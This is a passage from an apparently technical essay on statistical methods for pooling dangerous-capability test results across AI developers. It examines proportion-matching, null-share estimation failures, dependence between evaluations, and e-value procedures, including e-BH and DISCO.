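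The theorem also states how quickly the two analyses converge. For a total of m tests, the FDR of proportion-matching is r α plus an error of order v, where r is the pooled null share and v is the larger of (log m)/√m and the error of the worst null-share estimate. Its power differs from that of the joint analysis by an amount of the same order. Storey's estimator has an error of order 1/√m around its limiting value, so v is (log m)/√m if every developer uses it. A spacing estimator with a typical setting has an error of order m^(−1/4) around its own limit, up to a logarithmic factor. If one developer uses such an estimator, convergence is slower for all of them, because every local level depends on the pooled null share.

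The theorem gives a rate of convergence but leaves the constant in front of it unspecified, so the rate can't be read as a margin of error. It does show that the guarantee improves slowly. For 340 tests (log m)/√m is about 0.32, and for 34,000 tests it is about 0.06, so a hundred times as many tests reduces the error term by a factor of less than six. Developers with a few dozen or a few hundred tests each therefore can't rely on the theorem alone, and the simulations matter more. In their first paper, Pournaderi and Xiang simulated 50 sites and concluded that the method was robust to departures from its assumptions. However, the smallest site-size parameter they tried was 100, and the usual setting was much larger.

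### Three developers, one cut-off

Suppose that three invented developers agree on a joint FDR level of 0.1. Developer A has 200 tests and a null share of 0.9, B has 100 tests and a null share of 0.7, and C has 40 tests and a null share of 0.5. Assume that they estimate these shares perfectly. There are 180 + 70 + 20 = 270 true null hypotheses among the 340 tests, so the pooled null share is 0.794. The coordinator computes

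β = (10 − 0.794)/(1 − 0.794) = 44.7

and sends it back. A's local level is then 1/(0.1 × 44.7 + 0.9) = 0.186. B's is 0.071 and C's is 0.044.

A gets the most lenient level because its model has the fewest capabilities relative to the number of tests, and BH sets a stricter cut-off when a battery contains few real capabilities. If A ran BH alone at 0.1, its slope would be 91 and its cut-off would be lower than in the joint analysis, so it needs a higher level to reach the common cut-off. C's cut-off would be higher than in the joint analysis, so it needs a lower level.

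The value of the cut-off depends on F. Suppose each real capability shifts its test statistic by three standard errors on average, and the statistics follow a normal distribution. Solving F(τ) = 44.7τ then gives a cut-off of 0.0183, at which a real capability has an 82% chance of being flagged. The next table shows the average number of flags the formulas predict.

| | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
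| Tests | 200 | 100 | 40 | 340 |
| Real capabilities | 20 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Local level | 0.186 | 0.071 | 0.044 | – |
| True flags | 16.4 | 24.6 | 16.4 | 57.3 |
| False flags | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Share of flags that are false | 16.8% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. The joint FDR of 7.9% is the level of 0.1 multiplied by the pooled null share, as in any BH analysis of independent tests. Each developer's own rate follows the same rule with its local level, so A's is 0.9 × 0.186, or about 17%. None of these percentages depends on the assumption about three standard errors, because F cancels out of the formula. However, they are limiting values, and C's results in particular would vary a lot from one round to the next.

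If the developers raised the joint target to α/r, as Pournaderi and Xiang did in their simulations, the joint FDR would rise to the full 10% and A's own FDR to about 21%.

### The joint rate is nobody's own rate

The agreement guarantees a joint FDR of at most 10%, but about one in six of A's flags is false. Applying the joint figure to each developer's list would overstate the reliability of A's flags and understate that of C's. With this slope, a developer's own FDR exceeds 10% whenever its null share is above 0.83. At a null share of 0.95, it would be about 30%. The guarantee therefore gives the least protection to companies whose models have few of the capabilities, and these companies also lose the most from a needless delay.

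Efron found a real case of the same problem in brain scans of six dyslexic and six normal children. He compared the two groups at 15,443 locations. A combined BH analysis at level 0.1 flagged 198 locations, including nine in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves flagged no locations in the back and 281 in the front. His main argument for combining is that more tests make the FDR estimate more accurate, but he warns that it may accurately estimate the wrong quantity.

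Each developer can at least approximate its own rate by multiplying its estimated null share by its local level. It would make sense for developers to report this figure alongside any flags they disclose. The agreement doesn't require them to disclose any, since they pool only the cut-off. The flags never pass through the coordinator, who doesn't learn how many there were. Unless developers report their flags separately, nobody can compile the joint list to which the 7.9% applies.

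The pooled cut-off may not be worth having either. Under the same assumptions, A, B and C would get the following results if each ran BH separately at 0.1.

| | Separate cut-off | True flags, separate | False flags, separate | True flags, common cut-off | False flags, common cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0079 | 14.4 | 1.4 | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| B | 0.0278 | 25.8 | 1.9 | 24.6 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.0478 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 16.4 | 0.4 |
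| All three | – | 58.4 | 4.3 | 57.3 | 4.9 |

Together, the separate analyses find slightly more real capabilities with fewer false flags, and no developer has to send anything. Their joint FDR is about 6.9%. Each developer's own FDR is at or below 9%, whereas A's exceeds 9% under the common cut-off. All three developers expect more than ten flags, so they meet Efron's rule of thumb.

The separate analyses do better because they use the source of each p-value. Under the same assumptions, a p-value of 0.015 reflects a real capability about 45% of the time at A and 88% at C, but a common cut-off treats the two results alike. Running BH separately makes the cut-off stricter at A and more lenient at C, which roughly fits the difference in their null shares. Efron makes the general point that ignoring which group a result belongs to reduces accuracy.

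Pournaderi and Xiang knew that this was the comparison to beat. In their first paper, they called separate BH the only potential competitor at such a low communication cost, and expected to improve on its power considerably in some difficult cases. They left the comparison for the extended version. There, in an experiment with five sites whose shares of real effects ranged from 50% down to 10%, Pournaderi and Xiang found separate BH preferable to proportion-matching. The strength of the effects also differed between the sites, so it was not a test under ideal conditions. But the three-developer example satisfies the assumption of a common F and still favours separate analyses. (In the extended paper they also propose greedy aggregation, which sends more information and gives each site its own rejection region.)

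Pooling can help a developer whose capabilities are too rare for BH to detect alone, but it can also hide capabilities that a developer would detect alone. Suppose that real capabilities always produced p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1/60. They would then be 60 times as likely as true null hypotheses to fall below any small cut-off. A's slope of 91 is above 60, so A would flag almost nothing alone. The joint slope of 44.7 is below 60, so A would flag all 20 of its capabilities with the common cut-off. If the range were 0 to 1/25, the ratio would be 25, and the joint analysis would flag almost nothing. C, with a slope of 19, would flag all 20 of its capabilities alone.

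The remaining argument for a common cut-off is the earlier one, that equal evidence should lead to an equal response at every company. But in the three-developer example, a common cut-off would produce more false flags at A and more missed capabilities at C.

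## When the null-share estimate fails

The calculations for A, B and C assumed perfect estimates of the null shares. Real estimates will be off, and an overestimate is more dangerous here than in Storey's original method. Storey divided the level α by the estimated null share, so an overestimate makes the test stricter and it finds less. In proportion-matching, a developer that overestimates its null share gets a more lenient local level and flags too much. Storey's estimator tends to overestimate the null share.

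### Small test batteries

In the ideal case, p-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and real capabilities hardly ever produce p-values above 0.5. About 90 of A's 180 true null hypotheses should then have p-values above 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(180 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 6.7. The estimator divides this count by 100, so A's estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. The standard error is 0.08 for B and 0.11 for C.

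An error of 0.07 matters because the local level depends mainly on the estimated share of real capabilities, which for A is only 0.1. If β stays at 44.7, A's local level is 0.12 when the null-share estimate is one standard error too low and 0.41 when it is one standard error too high. The correct level is 0.186.

β also changes, because A has 200 of the 340 tests, and this reduces the swing a little. The table assumes that B and C still estimate their shares perfectly.

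| A's estimated null share | β | A's local level | A's own false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 37.7 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 0.90 (correct) | 44.7 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 0.97 | 55.1 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 1.00 | 62.2 | 1.00 | 90% |

C's estimate is less precise than A's, but the error matters less because changing the estimate by one standard error in either direction keeps C's local level between 0.038 and 0.052. The developers at risk from estimation error are those whose models have few of the capabilities.

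### An estimate of one

The method fails in the last row of the table, where the estimated null share is 1. The formula for the local level then gives 1/(0 × β + 1) = 1. At level 1, the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure compares the largest p-value with a limit of 1. No p-value can exceed 1, so the largest always passes, and A would flag all 200 of its tests, 180 of them wrongly.

Storey's estimate of A's null share reaches 1 whenever at least 100 of A's p-values are above 0.5. Even in the ideal case, this happens in about 8% of rounds, and in those rounds about three-quarters of the flags from all three developers would be false. Averaged over all of A's possible estimates, the joint false discovery rate (FDR) is about 14%, above the developers' agreed target of 10% and up from 7.9% under perfect estimation. A's own FDR rises from 17% to about 25%.

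The estimated null share is much less likely to reach 1 when the battery is larger. At a true null share of 0.9, this happens in about 17% of rounds with 100 tests but only 0.05% with 1,000. It happens more often when the true null share is higher. With 200 tests, it happens in 26% of rounds at a null share of 0.95 and in 53% for a model with none of the capabilities. If all three developers had such models, at least one would report a null share of 1 in about 90% of rounds, whereas separate BH analyses would raise a false flag in only 27%.

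### Models well below the threshold

The ideal case is also unrealistic. P-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly only if the model's ability lies exactly at the threshold on every one of those tests. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) observes that true values rarely lie exactly on such a boundary. A weaker model produces larger p-values. As Hoang and Dickhaus (2020), in *On the usage of randomized p-values in the Schweder–Spjøtvoll estimator*, explain, this makes the estimated null share too high. (The estimator in their title is Storey's without the maximum of 1.)

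Suppose that on each test without a real capability, the model's ability is one standard error below the threshold. For a test of 20 tasks with a threshold of 20%, this is a true success rate of about 11%. Then 84% of the p-values from true null hypotheses are above 0.5. A gets 151 such p-values on average, which would make its estimate 1.51 if estimates weren't capped at 1, so it reports 1 in practically every round. If the model's ability is only 0.14 standard errors below the threshold, A still reports 1 half the time.

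B would also almost always report an estimate of 1, while C's estimate would average about 0.84. Together, A and B would flag all 300 of their tests. If the gap were two standard errors, C would also report 1 in about 64% of rounds. The pooled null share would then be 1, and the coordinator would have to divide by zero to compute β.

Ordinary adaptive testing is safe in this situation. Seo, Lim and colleagues (*Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values*, 2025) simulated 5,000 tests with a null share of 0.9 and moved some or all of the null effects below the boundary. BH with Storey's estimator kept the FDR below its 10% target throughout. It lost power as more null effects moved down, even though this should have made the real effects easier to distinguish from the nulls.

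Small tests cause the same problem even for a model exactly at the threshold. With 20 tasks and a threshold of 20%, four successes give a p-value of 0.589 and five give 0.370, and no value between them is possible. A model with a true success rate of 20% gets four or fewer successes, and therefore a p-value above 0.5, 63% of the time. If all of A's tests were like this, its estimate would reach 1 in about 98% of rounds. With 100 tasks per test, it would still reach 1 in more than half. A developer can remove these jumps by replacing each p-value with a random value between it and the next lower possible one, but that doesn't help with models below the threshold.

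### What the theory and simulations cover

The published theory excludes these cases. The equivalence theorem assumes evenly spread p-values from true null hypotheses, null shares below one and estimates that converge to the true shares. In a second theorem, Pournaderi and Xiang allow estimates that stay too high, provided that for every developer

r ≤ (1 − r̄_i)/(1 − r_i),

where r is the pooled null share, r_i is the developer's true share and r̄_i is the value its estimate approaches as the tests multiply. In the three-developer example, A's estimate may approach at most 0.92, B's 0.76 and C's 0.60. A would exceed its limit if just over 51% of its p-values from true null hypotheses were above 0.5. If any developer's estimate approaches 1, the right-hand side is zero and the condition fails.

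Even when the condition holds, the theorem may guarantee very little. It bounds the FDR by α plus a term that grows with the differences between the developers' null shares. For A, B and C with perfect estimates, the bound is about 7, which is uninformative because an FDR cannot exceed 1.

The simulations give only limited reassurance about small batteries. In the 50-site simulations from their first paper, Pournaderi and Xiang gave each site between 100 and 100,000 p-values, with a level of 0.2 and 200 trials per setting. The share of real effects rose from 0.6% at the first site to 30% at the last. With 100 p-values per site, the formulas imply that Storey's estimator would return 1 at about seven of the 50 sites in a typical trial. Those sites would add nearly 700 false flags, in a network with fewer than 750 real effects. With 100,000 p-values per site, the problem would almost disappear.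 Pournaderi and Xiang plot the results but don't quote error rates in the text or mention the method failing.

In other experiments in that paper, the sites had unequal sizes, and the smallest had only about three p-values. But the largest sites held most of the tests, so a small site that flagged everything would barely have affected the joint FDR.

The journal version comes closer to the conditions of capability screening. In the smallest setting of the five-site experiment, which Pournaderi and Xiang ran 1,000 times using the spacing estimator, the site with a null share of 0.9 had only 20 p-values. With few tests, the sparsest stretch of p-values is sparse partly by chance, which tends to make the estimate too low and therefore less likely to reach 1.

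Neither paper describes a safeguard against a null-share estimate of 1. Both simulate null effects that lie exactly on the boundary, so the simulations don't show how the method would behave for models well below a threshold.

Real batteries may be much smaller than A's. The biology results in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra report came from eight tests with thresholds, and the model exceeded three of the thresholds. With eight tests, Storey's estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the three capabilities were real and the other five p-values were uniformly distributed, about 19% of rounds would give an estimate of 1. Adding the cybersecurity and AI research tests would help, but a company would need hundreds of tests to get a usable estimate, and even more if its model had few of the capabilities.

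### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to lower the maximum null share a developer can report. If A never reports more than 0.95, its local level can't exceed about 0.28 in the three-developer example. In the ideal case, this brings the joint FDR back to about 8.5% and A's own to about 18%. However, the developers would have to choose the maximum without knowing the true shares. If A's model had none of the capabilities and A reported 0.95, A would raise at least one false flag in about 28% of rounds, compared with 10% if A ran BH alone.

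A developer whose estimate reaches the maximum could instead run BH alone at the agreed level of 0.1. This is safer, but it creates an awkward jump in the local level. An estimate of 0.94 would give A a local level of about 0.25, and a slightly higher estimate would cut it to 0.1.

A lower maximum does not reduce the bias in the estimate. Hoang and Dickhaus try to reduce it by randomising the large p-values. The developer chooses a constant c between 0 and 1, replaces every p-value at or above c with a random number between 0 and 1, and divides the others by c. Most p-values from models well below the threshold are large, so this spreads them out between 0 and 1. Hoang and Dickhaus prove that the new p-values remain valid for common one-sided tests, including tests of a normal mean. The developer needs the new p-values only to estimate the null share and can still run BH on the original ones.

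Another approach ignores the largest p-values. Seo and colleagues describe a version by Tian and Ramdas that estimates the null share from the p-values between 0.25 and 0.5. The table shows the results of both approaches for A, whose true null share is 0.9. It gives the average estimate before capping at 1 and how often the cap applies.

| Estimator | Model at the threshold: average | Reaches 1 | One standard error below: average | Reaches 1 |
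|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey, cut at 0.5 | 0.90 | 8% | 1.51 | always |
| Randomised, c = 0.5 | 0.90 | 8% | 0.96 | 30% |
| Randomised, c = 0.2 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.92 | 12% |
| P-values from 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.92 | 28% | 0.43 | never |

Randomisation with c = 0.2 removes most of the bias, but A would still flag everything in about one round in eight, so it would need a lower maximum as well. The best value of c depends on how far the model is below the threshold and how clearly its real capabilities stand out, and A knows neither. The estimate also changes with each random draw, so a developer could redraw until it liked the answer, unless everyone had fixed the random numbers in advance.

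The estimator in the last row uses fewer p-values, so it is noisier when the model is at the threshold. When the model is below the threshold, few p-values fall between 0.25 and 0.5, and the estimate becomes much too low. This low estimate does no harm in ordinary testing, because such a model also produces fewer very small p-values. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) uses the same property differently, keeping only the p-values below a cut-off and dividing them by it.

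Proportion-matching, however, needs the differences between the developers' null shares, and these largely disappear from the estimates. With the model one standard error below the threshold, the average estimates from the last method are 0.43 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.34 for C, although the true shares are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The local levels are then 0.105, 0.095 and 0.092. The spacing estimator has the same weakness. With unlimited data, it would approach 0.20, 0.22 and 0.20, and the local levels would all be within 0.002 of 0.1. If the maximum were lower and all three developers reached it, the local levels would be exactly 0.1. In each case, exchanging numbers would lead the developers to do almost the same thing as running BH separately.

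Seo and colleagues go further and estimate the whole distribution of the null test statistics, then compute new p-values from it. In their simulations, the method kept the FDR near its target and found more real effects than the other methods whenever null effects lay below the boundary. In one comparison of tumour types across 5,746 protein sites, it flagged 400, compared with 260 for BH with Storey's estimator. But it estimates the shape of the distribution from the lower test statistics, assuming none of them come from real effects. Thousands of protein sites provide enough data for that, whereas C has only 40 tests. Developers with batteries of this size would do better with a method that doesn't estimate the null share, even if it sends a little more.

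## Dependence between evaluations

The calculations so far assume that test results are independent. In practice, one lucky draw of questions or one change to the testing software can shift many results together. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure is fairly robust to this dependence, but proportion-matching is much less so because it relies on a count of large p-values, which becomes erratic when results shift together.

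### Where shared errors come from

Dependence here means that chance affects several scores together, which is a problem when the same chance event raises several scores whose null hypotheses are true. Two models that can both troubleshoot virology experiments are not dependent in this sense, because both capabilities are real.

Within one company, tests of the same model often share questions, an AI grader and the software that runs the model. If the software works unusually well with this model, scores rise on all the tests. Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on testing many hypotheses about one model, allows the behaviours to be correlated in arbitrary ways.

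Companies also use some of the same tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used versions of SecureBio's virology test, for example, and SecureBio has evaluated OpenAI's models before release. If the questions on a shared test happen to be easier than typical questions of their kind, every company's score on it will be too high.

The scores rise together more if the same questions are easy for the models, and there is good evidence that they often are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of general benchmarks, two related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated relationship, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. More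 accurate models agreed more, so the problem is likely to be worse among the leading developers.

These percentages leave out how often two models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this, on difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond. It calculates how often both models give the same wrong answer, as a share of all pairings of their answers in which at least one is wrong. Almost any model is prone to certain wrong answers, so the paper bases its comparison baseline on how often the remaining models agree on them.

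Neither study covers dangerous capabilities, but the mechanism should be the same. Suppose two developers test similar models on the same 20 tasks. Each model has a true success rate of 20% on tasks of this kind, but both solve the same nine, so both developers get a p-value of 0.01. Both results come from one unusual draw of tasks. If the developers had drawn their tasks separately, the similarity of the models would not have made the results dependent. For the same reason, flags on a new model and its predecessor confirm each other only weakly if the developer reused the tasks.

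### What the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can tolerate

As Blanchard and Roquain (2007), in *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence*, recount, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH still controls the false discovery rate (FDR) under a form of positive dependence called PRDS, short for positive regression dependence on a subset. Call a set D of p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of D. PRDS then requires that, for every test i whose null hypothesis is true,

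P(the list of p-values is in D | p_i ≤ t)

never falls as t rises, whichever increasing set D one chooses. Roughly, a larger p-value on one true null hypothesis must never make large p-values elsewhere less likely. Independent tests satisfy this automatically. So do one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics if none of the correlations are negative.

Random factors that affect several tests usually move their capability scores in the same direction, so positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS) seems a reasonable assumption for most test batteries. It can fail when a developer randomly divides one pool of questions among several tests, because an easy question that goes into one test is missing from the others, which makes their scores negatively related. Nobody can confirm PRDS from a single round of results.

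Without any assumption about dependence, the guarantee is much weaker. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), the FDR of BH can then exceed its target by a factor of up to roughly the logarithm of the number of tests. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction removes this risk by dividing the level by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For the 340 tests of A, B and C, this sum is about 6.4, so a level of 0.1 falls to about 0.016. If each real capability again shifts its test statistic by three standard errors, a joint analysis at this level would detect about 37 of the 70 real capabilities instead of 57.

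Under PRDS, BH controls the average share of false flags across rounds, but the share in a single round can be much higher. Suppose that all 180 of A's true null hypotheses share a single p-value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that A's real capabilities are always detected. If A runs BH alone at 0.1, it raises no false flags in 90% of rounds. In the other 10%, it raises 200 flags, of which 180 (90%) are false. The FDR is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, the same as with independent tests.

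### Why proportion-matching is more fragile

In the same situation, Storey's estimator gives A almost no information about its null share, which is actually 0.9. When the shared p-value is above 0.5, A has 180 large p-values where at most 100 are expected, and it reports a share of 1. When the shared p-value is below 0.5, A has no large p-values and reports 0.

As before, a report of 1 makes A flag all 200 tests, and this now happens in half of all rounds. If B and C estimate their shares correctly, a report of 0 gives A a local level of 0.076, and A then flags all the tests only if the shared p-value is at or below that level. A's own FDR is therefore 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.076), or about 52%, compared with 9% for BH alone.

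If every true null hypothesis at B and C also had the same p-value, all three developers would report 1 in half of the rounds, and the exchange would fail because the coordinator would have to divide by zero. In the other half, they would all report 0, so every local level would be exactly 0.1 and the exchange would give the same results as separate BH analyses.

Blanchard and Roquain proved a related result for adaptive BH, which uses the estimated null share to raise the level. If all null hypotheses are true and all p-values are identical, adaptive BH with Storey's usual cut of 0.5 has an FDR of 50% when the number of tests is large. In this case, the FDR is high because the null share is underestimated.

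Identical p-values are an extreme case, but even a weak correlation causes much of the same harm. Suppose the results for every pair of A's true null hypotheses have a correlation of 0.1, so that a tenth of the variation comes from something all the tests share. The standard error of A's estimate rises from 0.07 to 0.24, and would still be 0.23 with unlimited tests. In about 35% of rounds, instead of 8%, A reports 1, which pushes its own FDR above 30%. The p-values here satisfy PRDS, so BH alone keeps the FDR at or below 9%.

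A simple remedy for ordinary adaptive BH is to count the p-values above a much lower cut. Blanchard and Roquain found the usual cut of 0.5 very unstable under dependence and obtained the best overall results by setting the cut equal to α. Mostow and Xiang (2026), in *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*, found the same pattern for the probability that the weakest flag on a list is false. They simulated 64 tests with a null share of 0.75 and varied the correlation from 0 to 1. The procedures with the worst violations also had the most variable null-share estimates. Under strong dependence, a cut of 0.5 did not control this probability, while a cut of 0.2 appeared to perform well throughout.

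The remedy is less useful for proportion-matching. The table shows how often A would report a null share of 1, assuming equal correlations and a model exactly at the threshold on every true null hypothesis.

| Correlation | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 49% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

A lower cutoff makes the estimate less noisy when dependence is weak. When dependence is strong, the p-values of the true null hypotheses move together and are more likely to fall above 0.2 than above 0.5. They then push the estimate to 1, which is harmless in adaptive BH but the worst possible error in proportion-matching.

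There is little theory on adaptive procedures for dependent tests. *Inequalities for the false discovery rate (FDR) under dependence* (2014) notes that the exact guarantee for Storey's adaptive test seems to be restricted to independent tests, though it offers modified versions for tests that are dependent only within blocks. Blanchard and Roquain devised adaptive procedures with a guarantee under positive dependence. These typically improve on BH only when a first pass flags more than about 60% of the tests, and Blanchard and Roquain found the improvement too small to recommend the procedures in practice.

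### The simulations with dependent tests

Pournaderi and Xiang tested proportion-matching on dependent p-values in their conference paper, again simulating 50 sites with between about four and 1,000 tests each. In one version, the correlation between two tests fell with their distance in the list, so that neighbours had a correlation of ρ, tests two places apart ρ², and so on. In the other, the tests came in blocks of 20, with a correlation of ρ within each block and none between blocks. They raised ρ from 0 to 0.8. They report the results only as plots and conclude that the method is robust.

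The journal version repeats the fading pattern with ρ up to 0.9, at five sites with 1,000, 800, 600, 400 and 200 tests. Pournaderi and Xiang describe the performance as "stable and consistent" but again give no error rates.

They also argue that the theory extends beyond independent tests. Their proofs rely on long-run averages settling at fixed values, which happens for many sequences with fading correlations, including normally distributed ones. This argument is sensible for a network of sensors, where distant instruments have little in common.

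The fading pattern fits capability tests less well. With ρ = 0.8, it gives two tests that are 20 places apart a correlation of only about 0.01. But a grader or software package that every test uses creates a correlation that doesn't fade with distance. The average then doesn't converge to a fixed value, which is why the standard error stayed at 0.23 with unlimited tests.

The 50-site experiment was also an easier case than A's because its largest site had the highest share of real effects, 30%, which kept that site's estimate far from 1. A has 200 tests, and only 10% of them reflect real capabilities. If its 180 true null hypotheses came in nine blocks of 20, with a correlation of 0.8 within each block, the standard error of its estimate would be 0.23, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.1 across the whole battery. So even the kind of dependence that the simulations covered could be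 a serious problem for a developer like A.

### E-values and the e-BH procedure

Another approach replaces p-values with e-values, which avoids both the null-share estimate and assumptions about how the tests depend on each other. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis holds. It is like the money a tester has left after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse for the tester if the hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis.

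For a test with a threshold of 20%, the developer could bet that the true success rate is 40%. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Nine successes in 20 tasks multiply it by 2⁹ × 0.75¹¹, or about 22. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier per task is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, and if the true rate is lower, the average is below 1. Models well below the threshold, which made the null-share estimates unreliable, therefore cause no false alarms here.

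Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to e-values and called the result e-BH. With K tests, the procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least

K/(kα),

and flags the top k tests. For the 340 tests at α = 0.1, the requirement is 3,400/k. A lone flag needs an e-value of 3,400, while twenty flags need 170 each.

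The procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values, and *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a short proof. Suppose e-BH raises R flags. Each false flag adds 1/R to the share of false flags, and its e-value is at least K/(Rα), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value. The share of false flags is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all true null hypotheses. Each e-value in that sum has an expected value of at most one, and there are at most K of them, so the FDR is at most α. Independence is not required, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

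This protection reduces power. In the bet above, 15 successes in 20 tasks would be enough for a lone flag, and 12 if there were 20 flags. The next table shows how many of the 70 real capabilities each procedure would find on average in a joint analysis, assuming independent tests and true success rates of 20% for null hypotheses and 40% for real capabilities.

| Tasks per test | BH | Benjamini-Yekutieli | e-BH |
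|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 4–5 | fewer than 1 |
| 54 | 61 | 43 | 44 |

The e-BH procedure is almost useless with small tests. With 54 tasks, it detects about as many capabilities as the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which gives the same protection and needs only ordinary p-values. If PRDS holds, both methods miss real capabilities unnecessarily.

The better reason to use e-values is that they can be combined across repeated tests. Suppose a developer's first screen gives an e-value of 8, and it repeats the test with new tasks and gets 25. Wang and Ramdas point out that multiplying them is valid as long as the second has an expected value of at most one under the null hypothesis, given the first, so the combined e-value is 200. The developer can look at the results after every task and stop at any time, whereas an ordinary p-value is no longer valid if the developer keeps adding tasks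 until the result looks impressive.

To benefit from e-BH, a developer generally has to build e-values from the raw results. It can convert p-values instead, but the conversion weakens the evidence. One formula from Wang and Ramdas, 1/√p − 1, turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 9. An e-value of 170 would require a p-value of about 0.00003. They acknowledge that e-BH will typically be no more powerful than BH if all the e-values are converted from p-values.

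### A test on AI models

Madras and colleagues used e-BH to search for patterns in the behaviour of AI models. An AI agent proposes a hypothesis, such as that a model writes longer recipes for a dish in French than in English, then tests it by prompting the model. They began with five existing approaches without a statistical safeguard, ranging from asking the model about itself to using an agent that keeps a research log. To check each claimed discovery, they repeated the test with 100 new queries. The average FDR of these approaches ranged from 0.4 to 0.95, and the FDR on individual tasks from 0.08 to 1.

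Madras and colleagues then reserved half of each approach's queries for testing its claims and applied e-BH at level 0.1. The FDR fell sharply, to around the target on average, though it reached 0.29 for one approach on an image task. They suspect that some of the hypotheses in such cases weren't properly testable. True discoveries fell by 36% on average.

Part of this loss occurs because e-BH requires K, the number of hypotheses, in advance. A developer that plans for 100 hypotheses but tests only 40 has to meet e-value thresholds 2.5 times as high as necessary. DISCO, a new method from Madras and colleagues, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. It works in rounds, multiplying each hypothesis's e-value by the new evidence. In their experiments, it stopped testing a hypothesis once the e-value reached 50 or after three rounds. In the standard version, the agent choosing the next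 hypothesis sees only which broad band each e-value falls into, not the model's outputs. Without such limits, the number of hypotheses could depend on the results in ways that invalidate the guarantee.

On the text tasks, DISCO made 7.11 verified discoveries on average, compared with 4.39 for the closest e-BH method that fixes K in advance. On the image tasks, the figures were 6.92 and 4.11. DISCO's measured FDR averaged about 1% or less, far below the permitted 10%, so DISCO may still be stricter than necessary. A simpler rule, which accepts any hypothesis whose e-value exceeds a fixed cut-off, made slightly more verified discoveries than DISCO on the text tasks, also with an FDR of about 1%. But this rule doesn't guarantee FDR control, and it failed to control the FDR in simulations where real patterns were rare, as dangerous capabilities may well be.

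### Running e-BH across developers

The DISCO experiments involved a single searcher, but e-BH would be easy to divide among several developers. The requirement K/(kα) is never below 1/α, so at a level of 0.1 only e-values of 10 or more can lead to a flag. Each developer could send the coordinator its number of tests and those e-values, without naming the tests. The coordinator would then find k and send back one cut-off. In the example with 54 tasks per test, the three developers would send about 58 e-values from 340 tests.

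They could send even less by exchanging counts in several rounds. In the first round, each developer reports how many of its e-values are at least 10. The coordinator divides 3,400 by the total and sends back the result as the next cut-off, and they repeat this until the total stops changing. With the average figures from the same example, the totals would be 58, 51, 44 and 44, and the final cut-off would be about 77. This gives exactly the same flags as putting all the e-values in one list. (Counts work for p-values too. Pournaderi and Xiang (2022), in *Sample-and-Forward*, prove FDR control under PRDS for a method that sends a few of them.)

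Developers can also share only their number of tests. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) states that the guarantee covers any set of S flags whose e-values are all larger than K/(Sα), however the tester chose the set. Each developer can therefore run e-BH on its own tests, using the joint total of 340 as K. Combining the lists can only increase S and lower the threshold, so the joint FDR stays at or below α. This is stricter than the full exchange because only a developer's own flags count toward S when it runs e-BH. If A found only ten strong results, for example, each would need an e-value of 340.

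All of these versions require the developers to fix some things in advance, including the total number of tests and the success rate each one bets on. If a developer chose the rate after seeing the score, a model without the capability could produce a large e-value.

A procedure that is valid under any dependence between evaluations can also fail if they share a bias. The lenient AI grader that turned a true success rate of 20% into an apparent 28% would make the stake in the bet grow by an average factor of 1.1 per task, even though the model is exactly at the threshold. After 20 tasks the expected e-value would be 6.7 instead of 1, and after 54 tasks it would be about 170.

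## Test batteries that differ between developers

No two developers run the same tests, which makes pooling their results a problem even when graders are accurate and p-values are correct. Their batteries can differ in the null share, how clearly real capabilities stand out, where the thresholds lie, and how much each test covers. Proportion-matching corrects only for differences in the null share.

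### Capabilities that stand out more at one developer

The formula for the local levels assumes that one curve F(t) describes the p-values of real capabilities at every developer. In practice, each developer has its own curve F_i(t). The curve rises steeply if the developer's tests have many tasks or its model is far above the thresholds, and slowly if the tests have few tasks or the model is only just above the thresholds.

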